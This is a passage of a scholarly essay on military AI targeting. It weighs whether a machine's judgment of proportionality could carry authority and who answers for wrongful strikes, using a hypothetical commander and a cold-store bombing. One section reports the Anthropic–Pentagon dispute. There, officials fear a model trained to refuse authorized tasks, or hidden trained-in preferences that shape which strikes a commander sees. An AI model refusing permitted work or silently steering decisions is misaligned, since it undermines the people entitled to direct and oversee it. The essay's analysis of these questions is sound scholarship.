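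According to the *dependence thesis*, an authority's directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people under it. The system should recommend against the heavy bomb because of the seven expected deaths and the small gain in safety at the crossing. If it has instead learned to propose whatever reviewers tend to approve, its recommendations don't rest on those reasons, even if they are often right. Someone who accepts the argument that machines cannot act for reasons will think that the system cannot satisfy the thesis. On a looser reading, the system satisfies it if its output changes when the relevant facts change, which engineers can test.

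Raz's *pre-emption thesis* may be the hardest for a commander to accept. An authoritative directive replaces some of the reasons that a person would otherwise weigh, and she should not add it to the pile as one more consideration. This can look like blind obedience, but a small calculation supports it. Suppose the commander and the system each decide the same 100 cases, all of which have agreed answers:

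| | Commander right | Commander wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 82 | 13 |
| System wrong | 3 | 2 |

The system is right 95 times and she is right 85 times. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, the decisions are all her own and she is still right 85 times. She benefits from the system's greater accuracy only if she sometimes follows it when she thinks it is wrong.

But the commander need not defer every time. Raz distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. A long sum may be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they repeat the addition, while a small mistake may be obvious, as when whole numbers add up to a fraction. Suppose she overrules the system only in the four cases where it seems to have made an obvious mistake, and she is right in three of them. The number of correct decisions rises from 95 to 97. If the system approved a strike on a building with a playground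 in the photograph, she could refuse without redoing its work.

The law also limits pre-emption, because she still has a duty to cancel an attack that proves unlawful, whatever the system recommended. Raz's account allows for this, since a directive may exclude only some reasons.

In a 2006 essay, Raz added a condition, often called the independence condition, that authority extends only to matters on which it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. He meant to exclude choices such as whom to befriend, where someone who always followed excellent advice would miss much of the point.

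A person who chooses her own friends badly suffers most of the harm herself, but if the commander insists on deciding for herself whether to kill and decides badly, the family next door dies. So although few decisions are graver than killing, the condition gives her little reason to refuse a better judge, unless her deciding matters to the people she might kill or to the community whose law she applies.

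Even a system that met all of these conditions would have authority only over the commander. Following it would not help the mechanics act on their own reasons, so Raz's account gives it no authority over them, and they would have no duty to stay in the building and accept its verdict. A human commander has no authority over enemy civilians either. The system's approval could help show that the commander chose the attack responsibly, but whether the attack is lawful depends on the attack itself.

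### Whether the commander could know that the machine is better

Raz added that people must be able to find out whether an authority meets his conditions. This causes the central difficulty for machine judgment:

1. The commander should defer to the system only if she has good grounds for believing that it decides such cases better than she would.
2. Those grounds come from comparing its decisions with answers that someone can establish independently.
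3. In close cases of proportionality, nobody can establish the answers.
4. Therefore she has no good grounds for deferring in those cases.

The difficulty also arises with people. In 2011, the philosopher Sarah McGrath pointed out that anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but people have no similar independent check on someone who claims superior moral knowledge. The problem is worse with a machine, because the usual substitutes for such a check, including the machine's own explanations, are also hard to trust.

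Two systems can agree in every easy case and still disagree in hard ones. This limits the reply that good judgment in easy cases is evidence of good judgment in hard ones, which is how people choose mentors. Suppose that reasonable commanders would accept anything from 2 to 10 civilian deaths to destroy the two launchers, and that one system accepts at most 2 while another accepts up to 10. Both would approve a strike expected to kill one person and refuse one expected to kill eighty. At the workshop, where seven deaths are expected, the first would refuse and the second would approve. A commander could test a system on thousands of clear cases without learning which of the two it was, or which was better.

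A more promising reply is to look for indirect evidence. Researchers could ask officers to decide hard cases in ten minutes and again after two days, without showing them the system's answers. If the officers who changed their minds mostly moved towards those answers, that would be some reason to think the system predicts what people conclude on reflection. This would not prove that their later view was right, but people accept similar evidence about wise colleagues. This approach would fail if the officers' answers were still as scattered after two days, which is quite possible given how little experts agreed in the study by Statman and colleagues.

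A defender of the machine can also reject premise 1. Both reasonable commanders in the workshop case probably decide lawfully, so the system doesn't have to decide better than they do. It only has to stay within the range of decisions a reasonable commander could make, and clear cases can test whether it does.

This seems to me the best legal reply, but it has an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose there are 100 strikes like the one on the workshop, each with seven expected deaths, and 60 percent of reasonable commanders would approve each one. If such commanders decide, about 60 strikes go ahead, with 420 expected deaths. A system with a limit of 10 expected deaths per strike approves all 100, with 700 expected deaths. A system with a limit of 2 approves none, and more soldiers may die at the crossing. Each decision may be defensible on its own, but together they amount to a policy about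 how much civilian lives are worth, and someone must be entitled to set that policy.

The last reply is that nobody has tested the commander's decisions about proportionality either, yet 900 soldiers act on them. That is true, and it shows that her authority does not rest only on being right more often. Her state appointed her and can dismiss her, the law applies to her, and an army needs somebody to give one answer when several are reasonable. A state could try to give a machine an office by passing a law that its decisions count, but it would still need to justify the appointment to the people those decisions affect.

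### The dignity objection

In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots. As Kalpouzos notes, Heyns accepted that robots would not typically act out of revenge, panic or prejudice. But he thought it might be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, and that if it was, no level of technical competence could justify it. In later work he based this objection on the dignity of the person killed.

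Peter Asaro argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012 that nobody may delegate the authority to kill to an automated process. He compared a decision to kill with a trial, where a person is entitled to have others consider his case, and argued that a killing without considered human judgment is arbitrary. In "Robots and Respect" (2016), Robert Sparrow saw the problem in the relationship between enemies. He thought that people owe each other some recognition of their shared humanity even in war, and that sending a machine to decide may express contempt. But he also thought the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics usually admit.

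The standard answer to the dignity objection is that killing with existing weapons is no more respectful. A gunner who shells a trench ten miles away does not know who is in it. A mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, and nobody considers the victim when it does. If dignity requires someone to consider each person before killing him, most of modern war violates it.

Defenders of the objection can accept part of this answer. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because of the harm to civilians. Defenders can also point out that the gunner, or his commander, has at least decided to attack the people in that trench. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins develop this distinction by arguing that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand what a life is worth. That arrangement covers a gunner at any distance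 but does not cover a machine, so on their view an officer who sends a machine to select targets wrongs the soldiers it kills.

This distinguishes artillery from autonomous weapons, but it depends on what soldiers have supposedly agreed to, and nobody asks them. It also doesn't apply to the mechanics and the family next door, who never gave up any right. If anything, they have a stronger claim to whichever method is less likely to kill them. Suppose the machine would cut each resident's chance of dying from 30 percent to 15 percent. Most of them would surely choose the machine, and it would be strange to refuse it for the sake of their dignity.

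The objection identifies a real loss when a person could have considered the case but didn't. A human signature does not prevent that loss. If the commander approves 228 strikes without reviewing them, the people those strikes kill receive no more consideration than they would from an autonomous weapon. Dignity is therefore a reason to have someone examine a strike where possible, but a weak reason to reject a machine that would save many more lives.

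### Whether the law needs members of the community it binds

Kalpouzos defends human judgment for a reason that does not depend on the victim. He thinks military technology has long promised armies a "double elevation". They would rise above their enemies by killing from a moral as well as physical distance, and above themselves by escaping the anger, fear and error of their own soldiers. The second ambition leads to the idea that war would be more humane if humans were less involved in it.

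Kalpouzos's examples are much older than language models. In the late 1960s, the United States hid sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos to detect body heat, vehicle noise and the smell of urine. Terminals in Thailand displayed the signals, which helped direct aircraft to their targets. In 1969 General William Westmoreland predicted an automated battlefield within ten years. Kalpouzos describes the operation as a complete failure, though the ambition to automate the battlefield continued after it.

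Keeping a person in the loop does not reassure him, because the person's thinking may become as mechanical as the software's. He would probably say this of an officer who checks only whether a target is male, and he fears that humans are becoming "killer robots". He wants people to act as "custodians, interpreters, and appliers of the law". They are responsible for the rules that govern their own violence, and they cannot meet that responsibility by encoding the rules once and leaving software to apply them.

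Later developments have weakened part of his argument. He relies on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that a machine would need something like a human body, human needs and human culture to judge correctly what is significant. He concludes that AI can never succeed beyond mechanical tasks. Language models now write competent legal analysis without bodies, though one can still doubt what they understand.

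His point about custody holds even if the machine is intelligent. "Excessive" gets much of its practical meaning from the decisions that armies make and defend, and from the criticism that follows. If a system made those decisions, its limit of 10 deaths could gradually become what everyone expects, even though no person had argued for it. A machine that only applied the existing pattern, even perfectly, would also preserve its faults, whereas people who belong to a community under law can object to a rule, break with past practice and persuade others to follow.

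This supports keeping people in charge of what the rules mean, but it is less clear that a person must apply them every time. Courts and officers could review a sample of the system's decisions, argue about them in public and order changes, which would also be a form of custody. Kalpouzos could reply that people who never decide cases lose the ability to criticize such decisions. That is plausible, and it would justify having commanders decide many cases, though not all.

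Membership also means less in war than in a national court. The commander does not belong to the mechanics' political community or answer to them. Both sides are bound by the same body of law and either could be killed under it, whereas the system is not bound by that law and cannot die.

### Whose norms the machine applies

Raz thought a directive could bind people only if it was, or was at least presented as, a person's or institution's view of how they should behave. It is hard to tell whose view the system's recommendation expresses. A designer chose the examples the system learned from and decided whether mechanics count as fighters in them. The supplier may have trained it to refuse certain tasks, and may forbid others by contract. The commander's headquarters can limit the number of expected deaths. A legislature can restrict all three, but it will rarely have considered anything as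 specific as a workshop.

Part of this question reached court in 2026 through a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US defense department, which the administration calls the Department of War. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department demanded access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

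Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a technical reason for the restriction on weapons, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and mistakes could be grave. He wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic also gave a moral reason, that dropping the limits would contradict its founding values. But it accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

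Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" in a meeting but publicly accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the department would depend on a "black box" whose maker might alter or disable it during a war. He also said that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If his account is accurate, the objection is serious, because an officer under fire cannot wait for a supplier's permission. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

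In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split over the designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could access, alter or shut down a model once the department was using it. The department remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

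On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorized. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not why. The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defense work.

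Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably rehear the case. That same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*). He complained that the company's terms ruled out managing battlefields and developing weapons.

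The courts have ruled on how the government treated a supplier, not on whether a machine may judge an attack, but the arguments on each side bear on whether a machine's judgment could have authority. Anthropic's technical argument is stronger than its argument from its own values. A commander who cannot test a model has good reason to listen when its maker warns that it is unreliable, just as she would listen to a manufacturer's warning about a faulty bomb. The company's values may justify its refusal to sell, but they do not bind her, and the company has no standing to decide how a country fights.

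The department is right about that, and its worry about hidden norms is reasonable even if Lin was right about the facts. The commander can read a contract term, and her superiors can buy from someone else. But a preference the supplier trained into the model may affect which of the 240 strikes she sees without anyone at headquarters noticing. Written rules are also a poor guide to what a model does. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's models readily marked military targets in a test, although the company's rules bar targeting software.

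Other suppliers set different limits. OpenAI's contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google's agreement allows autonomous weapons and target selection if there is "appropriate human oversight and control", according to the BBC's account in Dennis's *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (2026). The commander might formally satisfy that condition by approving all 240 proposals without reading them.

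The machine would still have norms if the supplier's restrictions were removed. "All lawful uses" permits the commander to use it for the workshop strike if the strike is lawful, but gives the machine no standard for deciding whether seven deaths are excessive. Its answer would still come from training data, a contractor's adjustments or a limit on civilian deaths that someone at headquarters entered. A legislature could require the army to record who made that choice and defend it in public, but could not permit more civilian harm than international law allows. At the river, the improved system counts the mechanics as civilians because engineers changed it. The commander may not know who ordered the change or whether the next update will reverse it.

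## Assigning responsibility for a machine's decision

On the first morning, before engineers improve the system, the commander decides not to wait for her legal advisers. She splits the 228 unreviewed proposals between two targeting officers and gives them an hour. At 30 seconds per proposal, each officer can review his 114 in 57 minutes.

One proposal is to bomb a cold store in the town. The system labels the building an ammunition depot because trucks arrive there every night. An officer reads the summary, checks the coordinates and approves the strike without opening the drone footage in the file, which shows people queuing outside with shopping bags. The trucks were delivering food. The bomb kills eleven civilians.

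The strike was unlawful. The building was not a military objective, and the commander's staff had time to check it before evening, so she did not do everything feasible to verify the target. But nobody wanted to kill civilians, and everyone involved can blame someone else. A responsibility gap exists if someone ought to answer for such a harm but it would be unfair to hold any particular person responsible.

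### The people behind the strike

The officer made the last decision and could have seen the queue with one click, but he could not have watched the footage for all 114 proposals. He could have told the commander that the task was impossible, though junior officers rarely find that easy the day before a battle. He deserves some blame for not objecting, but much less than if he had been given ten minutes for the file and not used them.

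The legal advisers never saw the proposal, and their job is to advise the commander, not to approve targets. They did that job if they warned her that she could not lawfully attack unreviewed buildings, but if they said nothing, they share the blame for the procedure.

The developer had trained the system on a front where trucks moving at night nearly always belonged to an army. The developer's manual stated that about 5 percent of the buildings and vehicles the system proposes as targets turn out to be civilian. A developer that hid this figure, or designed the screen so that officers overlooked the footage, would be far more to blame than one that published it.

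The commander is partly to blame because she set the pace, even though she knew the error rate and had already seen the system leave out three mechanics. She did not know that the cold store was civilian, but she knowingly risked such a mistake, as a driver who speeds past a school risks hitting a child. Her superiors share the blame because they gave her only two advisers and software that produces 240 proposals an hour.

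Several people are at fault for the cold store, and the commander seems to be the main one. Philosophers call the difficulty of dividing blame among them the problem of many hands, and it arises without AI too. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes an account by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan of how everyone involved in an airstrike can feel innocent. The person who estimated the casualties thinks the commander demanded a low figure, while the commander thinks she acted on good information.

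A true responsibility gap could exist only if everyone took proper care. If the advisers had reviewed the cold store for ten minutes and found only footage of trucks and guards, a reasonable person might have believed it was a depot. The attack would then probably have been lawful under the Galić test, and the deaths an accident. The arguments for such a gap are therefore strongest for autonomous weapons, which could do something that would plainly be a crime if a person had chosen it.

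### Matthias's argument from learning machines

The term comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary devices, whose operating manuals set out what they will do and so hand control from the manufacturer to the operator. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, its owner is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that go on learning after someone has bought them upset this arrangement:

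1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behavior only if she had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. A learning machine can come to behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could predict.
3. Therefore neither had enough control over that behavior.
4. Therefore it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for it.

One of Matthias's examples is a set of elevators that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower. One elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so even a perfect programmer could not have removed them all beforehand. Matthias did not think society would give up such machines.

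Matthias is too quick to infer a lack of control from unpredictable errors. The commander could not predict which of the 100 buildings and vehicles the system would get wrong, but she could predict that it would get about five wrong, and she chose to attack anyway. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors, but people are often responsible for taking a risk even when they could not foresee the exact outcome.

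If the risk was small, well understood and worth taking, however, nobody may be to blame for the rare failure. Matthias points out that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. This kind of gap in responsibility is familiar and much less disturbing than a machine deliberately doing what would be a war crime if a person did it.

### Sparrow's argument by elimination

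Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined exactly that. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow argues that nobody could justly answer for this:

1. An army may use a type of weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
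2. The programmers cannot justly answer for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sent it cannot either.
4. The machine cannot answer for anything.
5. There is nobody else.
6. Therefore an army may not use autonomous weapons of this kind.

Sparrow defends premise 1 by appealing to the respect that people owe even to their enemies. He argues that killing someone without anyone accepting responsibility treats the victim like vermin, and that the victim's relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why it was done. Armies would also have less reason to obey the law if nobody could identify the culprits. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible.

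The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, Sparrow thinks a weapon that learns from experience may make choices its programmers neither encouraged nor foresaw. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon responsible, as they would if she had ordered artillery fire. A commander who orders artillery fire knows that some shells will land off target and accepts responsibility when she gives the order. Sparrow replies that this treats the weapon's choices as mere inaccuracy. He argues that the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less the commander's order determines what it attacks, and the less fair it is to blame her.

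He compares such machines to child soldiers, who can make decisions that their commander does not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. The comparison shows that something can make choices without being able to answer for them. It is a weaker argument for excusing the commander, since most people would hold a warlord responsible for killings by the children he armed.

Sparrow also worries about decision-support systems. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to label nearby objects as friends or enemies, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if a label is wrong. The officer who approved the cold store as a target was in a similar position, but he had footage that would have exposed the error.

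### Replies to Sparrow

In 2019, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejected the claim that commanders lack control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. A person can control whether something happens without controlling every step that leads to it. If an autonomous aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers, a commander who could have kept it on the ground had some control over whether they died, even though she did not choose to bomb them. Officers already answer for soldiers, who also make their own choices. But this kind of control cannot be enough for blame, because the mechanic who refuelled the aircraft could also have kept it on the ground. The commander must also have had some reason to foresee the danger.

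Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly argues that the problem can be solved, because the military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among people of different ranks. This argument fits the cold store case well, since the officer, the commander and her superiors each made a different mistake. It helps less if nobody in the hierarchy did anything wrong.

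*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues against the idea that a machine could make real decisions but bear no responsibility for them. It holds that if the weapon really decides, it should be responsible, and if it doesn't, its behavior must result from people's decisions. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a good answer to this, because they make real decisions without being fully responsible for them.

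Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller instead challenged premise 1 in "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016). They argue that what matters most is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame for each death. An engineer may build a bridge that withstands all but the most extreme storms. If such a storm destroys it, people may die without anyone having done wrong. Likewise, if a weapon exposes civilians to no more risk than soldiers would, and its makers have met a suitable standard of reliability, a failure that the standard allows for need not be anyone's fault. If its makers have not met the standard, they are to blame. Public authorities must therefore regulate how companies design and build these weapons.

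This is a strong reply to Sparrow, but it places great responsibility on the official who decides how many wrongful attacks are tolerable. That decision affects civilian lives, and the official should have to defend it.

According to Bo, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller accepts that autonomous weapons create a gap in responsibility but thinks it matters only if it is larger than the one human soldiers already leave. For example, a soldier who attacks a vehicle because he honestly but mistakenly believes it is an enemy tank commits no crime. Bo replies that the comparison is hard to make because figures for human errors are lacking and because errors in AI-assisted strikes often have both human and technical causes, as they did at the cold store, so they can't simply be counted as one or the other. She also suspects that armies use the word "mistake" to hide failures they could have prevented.

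Together these replies close most of Sparrow's gap. If a weapon is likely to bomb surrendering soldiers, the commander who releases it is at fault. If the army has tested the weapon well and such an attack was very unlikely, the attack may be nobody's fault, but then premise 1 seems too demanding. The gap remains only in the rare case where a weapon that everyone had good reason to trust kills someone wrongfully. The victim's relatives then have nobody to blame, which is a real loss for them, but it does not show that using the weapon was wrong.

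### Whether the machine could answer for it

Sparrow thinks a machine cannot be held responsible for its decisions, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment. He considers docking its wages, restricting its movements, giving it electric shocks and destroying it, but argues that none of these would be punishment unless the machine could suffer and its suffering mattered morally. If people later found it was innocent, they would have to feel they owed it something. An army would then have to care about losing such machines as it cares about losing soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of building them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this problem the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

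Legal responsibility does not always require the capacity to suffer. A court can fine a company, which cannot feel pain. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, suggest that AI might eventually gain legal personality as companies have, though their proposal doesn't need it. Fining a company works because the company has money and its owners dislike losing it, but a targeting system owns nothing. A state could set up a fund in the system's name, but the money would be the state's, and the state could pay the victims directly.

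Engineers can retrain the system so that it stops mistaking food deliveries for ammunition. This may protect the next town, but it does not hold the system responsible for the eleven deaths. The states in the CCW talks have agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. A practical reason to support this position is that if a machine could legally take the blame, everyone who had chosen to rely on it could use it to avoid responsibility.

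### What remains after someone is punished

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps. On their account, convicting the commander over the cold store would close only some of them.

| Gap | What is missing | Effect of convicting the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame or punish | Closes the gap, if she is the right person |
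| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain to others why it happened | Leaves much of it open, since she cannot explain how the system read the evidence |
| Public accountability | Officials who must explain themselves to a court, parliament or public | Exposes her decisions, but perhaps not the decision to buy the system |
| Active responsibility | People who know in advance that they must prevent such harm, and are able to | Comes too late for this strike, but may make other commanders more careful |

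Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability. Public accountability may be harder to secure, because armies keep targeting secret. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. They examined six such bodies, in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive the notification today. The laws that give these bodies access to secret material often exclude particular ongoing operations. A similar rule for targeting systems might face the same obstacle.

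People can also close the culpability gap by blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the person nearest an automated system may take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its designers. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents that found investigators still focused on the pilot even as automated systems gradually took over control of the aircraft.

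After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that the software had never identified the victim as a pedestrian. They also criticized Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some responsibility, since watching the road was her job. But her guilt made it easy to overlook that the company had relied on one person to stay alert for hours while nothing happened.

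The officer who approved the strike on the cold store is likely to become a crumple zone. The army's rules may require him to examine all the evidence in every file, while its schedule allows him only 30 seconds for each. If so, an inquiry into any strike that goes wrong will find that an officer broke the rules. One way to tell whether he is mainly at fault is to imagine a more careful officer in his place. If she would have had to approve the strike just as quickly to finish on time, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the schedule.

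Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous machines do, so that it doesn't fall on junior staff. They call this "blank check" responsibility. A general who accepted it would have a strong reason to insist on good testing, and the public would know whom to question. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty. The general would be more like a minister who resigns over a mistake in her department, which can be honorable even if she doesn't deserve to be punished.

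### Intent and knowledge

A criminal court cannot convict a person merely because she is blameworthy. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

The two relevant war crimes in the Statute are intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive incidental harm. The officer intended to bomb the building, but he thought it was an ammunition depot. Scharf and Bazzy suggest that his responsibility depends on whether this mistake was reasonable. But Article 32 excuses a person whose mistake of fact means that he lacked the required intent or knowledge, and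 it does not require the mistake to be reasonable. A prosecutor could still argue that the officer suspected the truth and avoided checking.

The commander's position is more interesting because of the number of strikes. She knew that each of the 100 buildings and vehicles had about a 5 percent chance of being civilian. For any single strike, this is a risk, not knowledge that she is attacking civilians. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 targets are military is only

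0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 percent. She could therefore be more than 99 percent certain that she was attacking at least one civilian object. A prosecutor might say that she knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. Her lawyer would reply that she directed every bomb at something she believed was probably military, and that a court must consider each attack separately. The defense would probably win, but the argument shows that an army can make civilian deaths almost certain without anyone knowing that a particular target is civilian. According to Bo, nobody had faced prosecution for a war crime involving AI targeting as of May 2025, so courts had not had to decide such questions.

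Some courts have accepted a mental state short of knowledge. In the Galić case, the ICTY held that wilfully attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly, but not merely negligently. A commander who consciously ignored a serious risk would be at greater risk of conviction under that standard than at the ICC.

The developer is further from the strike in time and space. Bo asks when a programmer, or an official who reviewed the weapon, could have caused a war crime in the legal sense. The answer may depend on what harm that person could foresee. Engineers who published a 5 percent error rate that others chose to ignore would be very hard to prosecute. Bo expects prosecutors to focus more on people who failed to supervise AI systems, which makes command responsibility important.

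### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander may be held criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under her effective control. She is responsible if she knew or "should have known" that they were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have them investigated. This standard is much easier for a prosecutor to meet than the usual requirement of intent.

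Command responsibility still requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the officer honestly believed that the cold store was a depot, he probably committed none, and the targeting system cannot form the intent to commit one. Without a subordinate's crime, the commander cannot be held responsible under this doctrine, however careless she was.

The commander must also have had some warning. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, the ICTY's appeals judges rejected a negligence standard and required that he had information available that put him on notice of his subordinates' offenses. Malik and colleagues point out that the ICC's "should have known" standard is deliberately broader. But an autonomous system may act so fast that no information reaches the commander before the harm occurs. An officer who hears that her troops have beaten prisoners can intervene before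 it happens again. If a weapon has worked correctly for months and then attacks the wrong people within seconds, there may be nothing she should have noticed.

The commander at the river had warning of the system's errors from its manual and from the case of the mechanics. Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat such a system as a "digital subordinate". A commander has to train her soldiers, prevent their violations and discipline those who commit them. For a digital subordinate, training would mean proper design and testing, and prevention would mean monitoring the system and stopping it when necessary. Discipline would fall on the people responsible for the system. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a kind, because they influence which targets the system selects.

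Their other proposal is to treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that people who knowingly contribute to its unlawful attacks could be accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped to arm and organize the fighters who attacked the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him as an accessory who knowingly contributed to the group's crimes, rather than as a direct perpetrator. In their view, someone who deploys a targeting system despite a known and substantial risk of unlawful harm might be similarly guilty. This would remove the incentive for commanders and developers to stay ignorant of how a system works.

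The comparison with Katanga is weak in one important respect, because the fighters he helped intended to commit crimes, whereas the officers at the river had a lawful purpose. Article 25(3)(d), under which the ICC convicted him, concerns a group of persons with a common purpose, and a targeting system is not a person with whom the officers could share a criminal one. Scharf and Bazzy's argument also requires a mental standard close to recklessness, though they acknowledge that recklessness is usually insufficient for international crimes. The Katanga judges read Article 30 as requiring near certainty.

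Scharf and Bazzy think courts could make these changes without a new treaty. But Article 22 of the Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. A prosecutor could reply that command and accessory responsibility are not definitions of crimes, but treating software as a subordinate still looks more like making new law than applying existing law. It would be safer for states to create a specific offense of recklessly deploying a targeting system.

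Scharf and Bazzy reject a more radical reform, which would convict people without proof of any fault. Its supporters appeal to an ICTY doctrine that made members of a criminal group responsible for crimes outside their shared plan, but even that doctrine required the crimes to be foreseeable. The ICC has never applied the doctrine, and the tribunal for the Khmer Rouge's crimes in Cambodia rejected it.

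Armies can act without a change in international law, because military law in many countries already punishes neglect of duty. The United States, for example, can court-martial a service member for negligent dereliction of duty. Such a charge fits the commander's conduct better than a war crime charge would, because it describes what she did wrong. But her own army would have to bring it, and might have to admit that it gave her too few lawyers.

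### The state and Crootof's war torts

In principle, a state is much easier to hold responsible than an individual. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles of 2001, the conduct of a state's organs is the conduct of the state, and an army is one of its organs. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds whether a person or a machine carried out the act. No one has to prove criminal intent either.

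The state is responsible only if it also broke an international obligation. It did so at the cold store, because its commander failed to verify the target as Article 57 requires. It therefore owes reparation even if no individual committed a crime. In the careful version of the case, where everyone reasonably believed that the building was a depot, there may be no breach and so no duty to make reparation.

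Even when a state owes reparation, victims can seldom make it pay. Foreign courts usually grant a state immunity for what its armed forces do in war, and the victims' own government may be too weak to press the claim. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target, an error Scharf and Bazzy attribute to overreliance on data. The Pentagon called the strike a tragic mistake and offered condolence payments, but punished nobody.

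In "War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons" (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Criminal law suits such cases poorly because it exists to punish moral wrongdoing. In domestic law, a factory owner may have to compensate an injured worker without having committed a crime. Crootof wanted states to be similarly liable for serious violations of international humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons, which she called "war torts". Her 2022 article "War Torts" extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

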